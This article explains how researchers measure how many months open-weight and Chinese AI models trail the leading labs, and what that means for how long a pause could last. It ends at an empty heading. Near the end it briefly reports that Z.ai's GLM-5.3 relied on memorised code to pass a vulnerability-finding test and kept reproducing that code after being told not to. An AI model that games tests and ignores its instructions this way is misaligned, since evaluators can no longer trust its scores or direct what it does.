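# How far other AI developers trail the leading labs, and how long a pause could last before they catch up

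## What "months behind" means

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and a larger number trail them by a gap that researchers usually measure in months. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date. Outsiders can test only the models companies release, so almost every published figure describes the public frontier. A lab may have reached the same level earlier with an unreleased model.

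### Who leads and who follows

In late 2026, three American companies had the most capable publicly available models: OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their best models are closed, meaning that customers send requests to the company's service and never receive the model itself. This group can change. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), placed Google behind the best Chinese developers on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google had rejoined the group by October, when *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed its Gemini 4 Argon with the same score on that index as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

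A second-tier developer has large resources, but its best closed model trails those of the leading labs. Meta is the clearest case. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 155 on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month earlier, scored 158.

Makers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Most of the strong ones are Chinese: Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's testing body, AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, ban them, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. "Open-weight" describes a model rather than a company, and many companies make both open and closed models.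 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched the closed GPT-5 in August 2025, and the open model scored 9 points lower on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba sells Qwen3-Max only as a service. A follower is any developer that is behind the frontier and trying to reach it, whether its models are open or closed.

The gap matters to a pause because a developer that stops can lose its place to one that continues. Anthropic warned in its February 2026 scaling policy that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Governments have the same worry about countries. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies in September 2026 to slow down, the Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, replied that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), in *US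 AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Some analysts doubt that this edge should be measured in months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, locates it in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. But any estimate of how long the leaders could pause still has to start from the gap in time.

### Three measures of the distance

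Suppose a leader's best model scores 100 in January and its next model scores 110 in June. Also in June, a follower releases a model that scores 100.

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier had the follower's current score. Here it is five months, from January to June. The score gap is the difference between their scores on the same date, here 10 points. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's current score of 110, and in June nobody knows how long that will be.

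How long a pause could last depends on the forward-looking lag. If the leader stops in June at 110, its lead lasts for as long as the follower takes to climb from 100 to 110. Most studies instead report the backward-looking lag, because it requires only scores and release dates. As scaling01 points out, the forward-looking lag is a forecast, and it depends on assumptions about the follower's computing power, its talent and the help it gets from AI in research.

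The backward-looking lag measures how long an earlier pause could have lasted before the follower caught up. If the leader had stopped at 100 in January, the follower would have drawn level in June, assuming the pause didn't change the follower's pace. The five months from January to June are therefore also the forward-looking lag as of January. How long a pause starting today could last depends on the follower's speed from here. The follower needs another five months to reach 110 if it gains two points a month, or ten months if it gains one.

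A sudden jump at the frontier widens the score gap without changing the backward-looking lag. If the leader's June model had scored 130, the lag would still be five months, because the follower would still be where the leader was in January, but the score gap would triple to 30 points. Something like this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the earlier trend. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, scaling01's trend lines put the Chinese frontier about six months behind by the backward-looking measure. Mythos Preview did not affect scaling01's direct comparison of Kimi K3 with earlier American models, because Kimi K3 was far below its level. The Chinese trend line reached that level only in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch. AISI similarly warned that the lag it had measured in hacking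 ability did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the newest jumps.

The score gap, by contrast, registers a jump on the day it happens, but converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind by the backward-looking measure and, on the same day, 9 points below the best closed model. Epoch AI's averages for the first five months of 2026 were four months and 8 points. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

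### How many benchmarks become one score

All three measures require a single number for each model, but developers and testers produce results on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. No single benchmark can supply that number for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within months or years of their introduction, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. A test hard enough to separate the best models gives every weaker model a score near zero. Models are also not all tested on the same benchmarks.

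School examiners met this problem long ago, with students who had sat different papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the record of who answered what. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest form of the theory, with one parameter per task:

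p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ turns the difference, θ − δ, into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, p is 0.5. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, p is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73.

CAISI scales θ so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. In its May 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher, so its odds are about 3 to 1, a 75% chance. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher, so its odds are about 12.5 to 1, a 93% chance. On a harder task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 20% of the time, Opus 4.6 has about a 43% chance and GPT-5.5 about 76%.

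In that example, the gap in ability is constant, but the gap in percentages changes with the task and almost disappears on tasks that are very easy for all three models. This partly explains why DeepSeek V4 Pro came within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest in CAISI's set but fell 34 points short on PortBench, a test of translating software from one programming language to another. Averaging raw percentages would combine the two kinds of result without accounting for how much each reveals about ability.

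A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results. A task that only strong models solve is rated as difficult, and solving it then counts as evidence of high ability. The formula uses only the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding the same constant to every θ and every δ doesn't affect the fit. Whoever builds the scale therefore has to choose a reference point.

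Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses whole benchmarks instead of single tasks and adds a slope for each one. The expected score becomes σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how fast scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models near that level but of little use far above or below it, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

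The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still have comparable scores if other models were tested on both. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. According to its *FAQ*, a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. An old model's score can change when new results are added. When the index began, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that the research organisation METR measures: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that relation still held in 2026, an 8-point gap would mean that the leader could handle tasks about three times as long.

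The weakness of any such index is its assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot, but use one for simplicity. Their index fit well on most benchmarks with plenty of data, but its errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while Google's models tended to do the opposite. A follower can therefore catch up in programming while remaining well behind elsewhere, and the composite lag will blend the two. Developers can also distort the index by training for well-known tests.

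Unlike ECI, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses weights that people choose. scaling01 therefore considers it a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability, since it ignores how hard each benchmark is and gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. A point on this index is not the same size as a point on ECI.

### Why the lag jumps from month to month

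Companies release models every few weeks or months, and their public scores do not change between releases, so a follower's measured lag grows until its next release. In the invented example, the follower's June model is five months behind when it comes out. If the follower releases nothing more until October, the lag grows to nine months by then, even if neither company has changed its pace. If the October model scores 110, which was the leader's level in June, the lag drops to four months.

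How far behind a model is depends on the date at which the lag is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December the same model, unchanged, was 93 days behind because another 29 days had passed. Moonshot AI had offered the model through its own service since 23 October, and measured at that date the lag was 52 days.

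The score gap can also change suddenly when either side releases a model. In October the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, relayed Artificial Analysis's estimate that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By 4 December the same model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Very different figures quoted in early November and a month later could therefore both have been right.

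The leader's scores rise in steps, which also makes the lag harder to date, because a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leading models. An analyst can measure from the model just above, from the one just below, or from a smooth curve through all the scores. Kimi K3 scored between two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, which gave scaling01 a range of 4.4 to 5.3 months, compared with 6.1 months from the fitted curves. Curves reduce the effect of irregular release dates, but they also hide a real change of pace until several more models confirm it.

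Epoch AI handles the steps by averaging the daily lag over a period. Because the scores are uncertain, it also needs a rule for when an open-weight model has caught up with an older closed one. It refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of those fits. This lenient rule gave an average lag of four months for early 2026. The same data would have given six months if Epoch AI had required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher.

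## What composite benchmark scores show

Published estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the public frontier range from 20 months, on one benchmark in 2024, to about two months in the spring of 2026. Open-weight developers narrowed the gap over that period, but estimates for a single model, made within weeks of each other, also differ by a factor of four. Most of that difference comes from the choice of tests, their weights, and the rule for deciding when a model has caught up.

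### Epoch AI's estimates, 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI first measured the gap in 2024, one benchmark at a time, before it had a composite index. It found the best open-weight models 6 months behind on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and 20 months behind on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The middle of that range is about a year. At the time, OpenAI's o1 led the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on a set of hard mathematics problems. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the gap on the mathematics problems shrank to 2 points.

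In October 2025, Epoch AI published the first ECI estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. Epoch AI calculated the lag by plotting the best open and best closed scores against time and averaging the horizontal distance between the two lines over the range of scores that both had reached. The lag varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Closed models regained the lead when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

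In January 2026 Epoch AI compared countries instead and found Chinese models seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14 months. That average is twice the lag the October study found for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. Differences in method push the January figure up. The October study counted Meta's Llama models as open-weight, while the January study counted them as American, which moved some of the strongest followers of 2024 into the leading group. The January study also treated two models as equal only if their scores were within 1 point, while the October study had a wider tolerance and accepted any difference too small to be statistically significant.

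The third difference is that the October average gives equal weight to each point on the score scale, while the January average gives equal weight to each day. The frontier moved little in the year after GPT-4, so the long wait for a Chinese model at that level covers many days but only a few points, and it counts for more in the January average.

When Epoch AI published the January figure, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 did so at the end of January, more than nine months after o3's release. It scored 148.2 to o3's 147.3 in the data Epoch AI published in May.

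The May 2026 estimate again compared open models with closed ones and gave the four months and 8 points already mentioned. Epoch AI calls this gap slightly larger than the October result. That is weak evidence that the gap had widened, since four months lies well inside October's confidence interval and Epoch AI had changed the averaging method. At the end of October 2026, the May estimate was still the latest figure for general capability in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject. The later entries cover single skills. In September, for example, Ament and Burnham tested whether models could reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

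### How the same data give four months or six

The May estimate covers the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those released by then. It then finds the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that open model, and counts the days from then to the day in question. The published lag is the average of the 148 counts.

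The random resamples used to decide what counts as significantly better come from the bootstrap, a standard method for measuring how much an estimate depends on the particular data behind it. Epoch AI draws benchmark results at random from its full table, putting each one back before the next draw, so some results appear several times and others not at all. Refitting the index to this resampled table gives every model a slightly different score.

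Two models are always compared within the same altered table, because a table with more of one kind of benchmark can raise or lower the scores of all recent models together. Comparing within one table cancels that shared change. The open model needs to score higher in only 5% of the tables to count as level.

The 5% rule can shorten a measured lag, as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 illustrates. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. If catching up requires a higher best estimate, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. But the difference of 2 points is small compared with the uncertainty in either score. Suppose the bootstrap finds that Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in 10% of the altered tables, and does about as well against the models OpenAI released in December, which scored around 154. Under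 the 5% rule, the lag is then measured from 5 February, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models scoring above 155, and it falls to about two and a half months.

Over the whole period, the average lag is four months under the lenient rule and six under the stricter one. Six months is the better guess at the true lag. The lenient rule requires an open model to win in only 5% of the tables, so it dates the catch-up to the earliest moment consistent with the data. It also makes it easier for a model with fewer results to count as having caught up, because its score is more uncertain.

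Measuring the score gap requires no such rule, because each day has one best open score and one best closed score. Epoch AI estimates that the gap averages 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch AI says its figures may still be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because closed labs do not always release their most capable models. The average also omits one of the top open-weight models, V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released on 24 April but which did not yet have enough results for an ECI score in May.

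### Artificial Analysis scores and the long-run trend

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on most major models, and its scores have generally produced shorter lags than Epoch AI's. Its *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) reported that the American lead over China had shrunk from more than a year to less than three months. Epoch AI's series for the two countries never fell below four months. At the time, the Artificial Analysis index consisted of five tests of exam questions or mathematics problems and two of programming. Chinese developers had concentrated on exactly these skills in their reasoning models.

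The longest series on this index is by yaroslavvb, who in June 2026 reviewed 324 open-weight models, selected the 23 that had set an open-weight record on release, and measured the backward-looking lag of each. The lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, released that March. In spring 2026 it ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

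The ten-month peak is doubtful, so the fall to about three months may be smaller than it looks. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, DeepSeek V3 scored 132.3, above the 130.0 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been the best closed model until 12 September 2024. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 was about three and a half months behind. The two results probably differ because yaroslavvb applied the 2026 version of the index to every model, including old ones. On tests this hard, older models have similar low scores, so a few lucky answers can change their order. yaroslavvb warns that the order of the 2023 models is noisy for this reason, and removed one small model, Solar Mini, that had scored above several stronger open models of its time.

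*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, concludes from the same problem that no single index should cover the whole history. It divides that history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), each with its own set of benchmarks. It sets the best result in an era at 100, averages the benchmarks with equal weight, and measures how long open-weight developers took to match the closed model that started the era. OpenAI started the reasoning era with o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek R1 matched it 8.5 months later. The agent era starts with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 overtook after 4.8 months.

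Cloutier and colleagues see the catch-up time halving with each era. Three eras are not many, and the last halving depends on which model is used as the starting point. GPT-5.2 came out two weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests, and GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. Still, their figures are more useful than a daily average for estimating how long a pause could last, because they measure how long followers took to reproduce a new kind of model after it appeared. As a caution about what matching means, they note that they kept using Claude Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 outscored it on their tests.

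Raschka deals with changing tests in another way, by using a second scale from the same company. The Artificial Analysis Progress Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, estimates general capability by item response theory across all of the company's tests, much as the ECI does. On this scale there is little sign of a steady decline:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at publication |
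|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the frontier at release was only a week shorter than that of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out more than two years earlier. These are selected flagship releases, so they reveal little about the months between releases, when the lag grows. But they suggest that the best open-weight models released in 2024 and early 2025 were already two to four months behind the frontier when they came out.

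The most recent estimate of the lag in general capability is 93 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. It then scored 337, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. The choice of scale affects this model's lag too. On the Progress Index, it was about level with Claude Fable 5.1. Willison reported at its launch that it scored 55 on the company's better-known Intelligence Index, against 53 for Fable 5.1, and that only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, with 58. On that index, the lag would be measured from the release of Opus 5.5 instead.

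Extending any of these trends forward is risky. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, used the Intelligence Index to predict that open-weight models would catch up with the frontier on that date. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model to be three months behind.

### CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

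CAISI has published two evaluations of leading Chinese open-weight models since late 2025, and both are less favourable to them than the Artificial Analysis scores. The first, in December 2025, covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The evaluation did not estimate its lag in months.

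The scores allow a rough estimate of how far a model trails, which depends on the skill tested. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% and GPT-5, then three months old, scored 89.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking did slightly better than GPT-5 on one mathematics contest. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, it scored 56%, while Claude Opus 4, then more than five months old, scored 67%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. An index made mostly of exams would put Kimi K2 Thinking about three months behind, and one made mostly of agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, would put it five or more months behind.

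The second evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, did give a lag. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains, giving equal weight to each domain and, within a domain, to each benchmark. Spread over the nine, that rule produces the following weights:

| Benchmark | Domain | Weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
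|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 20% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software | 10% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 10% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 10% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 10% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 97% | 92% | 100% |
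| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 94% | 99% |

From these results, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 on its capability scale and GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. The earlier American model with the closest score was GPT-5, released a little over eight months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI also used 35 models and 16 benchmarks to draw trend lines through each country's leading models, which were also roughly eight months apart.

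DeepSeek V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points, which is small compared with the 460-point gap. That margin covers only the uncertainty from using a limited number of tasks. It does not account for the choice of benchmarks, and other reasonable sets of benchmarks gave different answers for this model.

### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro is two months behind, or eight

DeepSeek's own estimate lies in between. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares the model with closed ones on standard reasoning benchmarks and concludes that it trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quoted the admission and added that to its writers the distance felt greater. Together with yaroslavvb's figure and CAISI's, that makes five different readings of one model:

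| Estimate | Months behind | Closed models used for comparison | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | 2.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| CAISI, reading DeepSeek's results | about 2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Benchmarks DeepSeek reported |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, reasoning | 3 to 6 | GPT-5.2 and 5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Standard reasoning benchmarks |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, agent tasks | at least 5, from release dates | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek's internal test |
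| CAISI, own evaluation | about 8 | GPT-5 | Nine benchmarks in five domains |

The choice of tests accounts for the largest part of the spread. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index, which is similar to the version yaroslavvb used. Only one of them, GPQA Diamond, is among CAISI's nine. The index's other tests include office work, customer service for a bank, command-line tasks, research-level physics and recall of facts. CAISI instead has hacking, abstract puzzles and contest mathematics. Both sets contain agent tasks, so they don't divide neatly into practical and academic. The index gives agent tasks more weight and produced the shorter lag.

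DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro were uneven. *The Gap Closes Again*, a newsletter article on the release, collected some of them. The model scored 93.5 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of longer command-line tasks, it scored 67.9 to GPT-5.4's 75.1, and on a test of factual recall it scored 57.9 to Gemini's 75.6. An index built from tests like LiveCodeBench would place the model at or near the frontier.

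Weighting affects the result of CAISI's evaluation. On six of the nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 88% and Claude Opus 4.6, which is less than three months older, averaged 87%. These six alone would support DeepSeek's account. On the other three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench), V4 Pro averaged 41% and Opus 4.6 averaged 56%. Those three carry half of the weight because hacking and abstract reasoning each count as a full domain but have only one test.

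CAISI's weighting is defensible because the six benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did well barely separate the American models from one another. GPT-5.5 averaged 92% on them, only 5 points above Opus 4.6, but led it by 20 points on the other three. Nearly every strong model does well on the six, so a tie on them is poor evidence of equal ability. CAISI's heavy reliance on single tests is harder to defend, especially for hacking, where it estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the tasks.

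The difference between a lag of two months and DeepSeek's estimate of three to six comes mostly from the rule for matching models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning and fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models it beat were between four and five months old, give or take a week, and the two still ahead were about two months old. Counting from the first closed model still ahead therefore gives a lag of two months, while counting from the models already beaten gives four to five, near the middle of DeepSeek's range.

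A match also depends on how the closed models rank among themselves. yaroslavvb paired DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it was the first closed model to reach DeepSeek's score on the Intelligence Index. On the ECI, Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which was three months older. A follower exactly as good as Sonnet 4.6 would therefore be 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index and at least five months behind on the ECI. Readers of another study, *How far behind are open models?*, ran into the same problem. One calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind if paired with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and eight to nine months behind if paired with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro.

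Release timing affected the public verdict on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not its backward-looking lag. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before V4 Pro came out, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 a week earlier. *Model Drop*, a newsletter review, found V4 Pro close to the frontier of 1 April but a generation behind the frontier of 23 April, which it trailed by 3 to 15 points on shared benchmarks.

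CAISI's result drew the objection that an American agency had found American models best on tests it had made itself. One possible reading, according to a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, was that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks and that the model was less capable on unfamiliar tasks. The commenter's less charitable reading was that the US government was reporting success on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter added that agent tests are easy to get wrong, that testers can skew the results by missing more setup faults for some models than for others, and that a Chinese agency might well have reached the opposite conclusion.

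CAISI answers the charge of selection by saying that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not choose tests by their results. That rules out dropping the tests on which DeepSeek did well, and the suite includes several of them, but the original choice of tests may still not have been neutral. The complaint about secret tests applies fully only to PortBench, which has a tenth of the weight. The ARC Prize Foundation, a private organisation, owns the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and CAISI built its hacking test from exercises on a platform that Arizona State University developed. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 14 on the hacking test.

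Faults in the setup are harder to rule out. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the company's own result on GPQA Diamond, which shows that the model was working properly on exam questions. Agent tests also depend on the software that lets a model use tools and on how much text it may produce. CAISI gave every model the same software and text limit, which may suit some models better than others, and it acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'. DeepSeek's internal test of agent tasks is the best evidence that the setup does not explain the whole gap. In that test, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, then almost seven months old, and came close to matching Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old. Although DeepSeek chose the test and ran it under its own conditions, the lag was still more than twice as long as the one on the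 Intelligence Index.

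## What held-out tests and hacking tests show

Many of the benchmarks behind the composite scores are public, so a developer can train on the questions, on purpose or by accident. Open-weight models tend to trail by more on held-out tests, whose questions are not public. Hacking tests show that a gap in one skill can look enormous in July and mostly close by September.

### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

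The most direct comparison of public and held-out tests is a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong, the same study whose readers tried to put a date on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It covers nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. The public ones are mostly exams and standard programming tests, such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU. The private ones include FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), the ARC-AGI puzzles, METR's time-horizon tasks and WeirdML, which the researchers run themselves.

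For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually every 5%. They measured the time from when the first closed model reached a threshold to when the first open-weight model did. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the lag at each shared threshold was about 4.3 months. The study has about 110 such measurements.

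Like any backward-looking lag, each reading is also how long a pause at that level would have lasted before an open model caught up. The researchers date each reading by the open model's release. Using the closed model's release date would make recent gaps look too short, because the only recent closed models with a measured gap are those that open models matched quickly.

At the time of the study, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap on both kinds of benchmark was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and had grown since.

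That growth conflicts with the shrinking lags found by yaroslavvb and by Cloutier and colleagues. The two groups showing growth have no benchmarks in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the growth is real. But 110 readings over more than three years is only six or seven per benchmark, and private testers are slow to run open models. According to one reader, METR last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. One of the researchers had expected DeepSeek V4 Pro to shorten the gap more than it had so far, and thought later results might still shorten it further.

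The method also gives longer lags than a comparison of top scores would. When an open model passes several score levels at once, the method records a lag for each, and the lags are longer at the lower levels because the leading labs reached those earlier. This is why Kimi K2.5 has a measured lag of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, although the model was less far behind than that. Ten months is still how long the lead at that score level lasted.

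### Training to the test

Results on public and private tests probably differ mainly because developers train to the public ones. The crudest way is to train on the test questions themselves. This can happen by accident if a developer fails to remove the copies of popular benchmarks in the web text used for training. A developer can also write practice problems that resemble the test, or build many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score. All of these methods raise the score more than they improve the skill the test is meant to measure.

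Closed labs can also train to the test, so the practice affects the gap only if followers do it more. The LessWrong researchers think they do, because large closed labs have more business customers, more feedback from real use and probably more varied data, which makes benchmark scores less important to them. They also suspect that some training to the test happens on private benchmarks, since developers practise on the kinds of task that are easy to mark. The gap in everyday work would then be larger than 8 to 10 months, although they call this speculation.

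A small experiment at Epoch AI fits that guess. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. No model could reliably meet the organisation's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even on those. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate the lag in months.

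Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, is a better-documented case. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 42% on PortBench, a software-translation test that CAISI wrote and has not published, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, the two were only 4 points apart, at 75% and 79%.

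Part of that contrast could be a ceiling effect, since strong models all score near the top of SWE-Bench Verified. Comparing odds instead of percentages removes some of this effect. Opus 4.6's odds of success were about 1.2 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and about 2.1 times on the unpublished one, so its lead is still larger on the unpublished test. This doesn't prove that Z.ai trained to the public test, because the unpublished test involves translating whole programs, while SWE-Bench Verified involves repairing faults in them.

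The 17-benchmark study has the same weakness on a larger scale. All three benchmarks it classes as reasoning tests are private, and reasoning shows the largest gap of any category. If followers are worse at unfamiliar problems, private tests would show a longer lag even if nobody had trained on public ones. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write new questions like those in an old public test and compare scores on the two.

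Code that a model remembers from training can also distort its score on a hacking test. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that remembered code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs it gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. When Irregular told the model not to reproduce remembered code, it repeatedly did so anyway. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so the problem makes scores on such tests less informative but doesn't necessarily favour open or closed models.

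### What may exaggerate the gap on private tests

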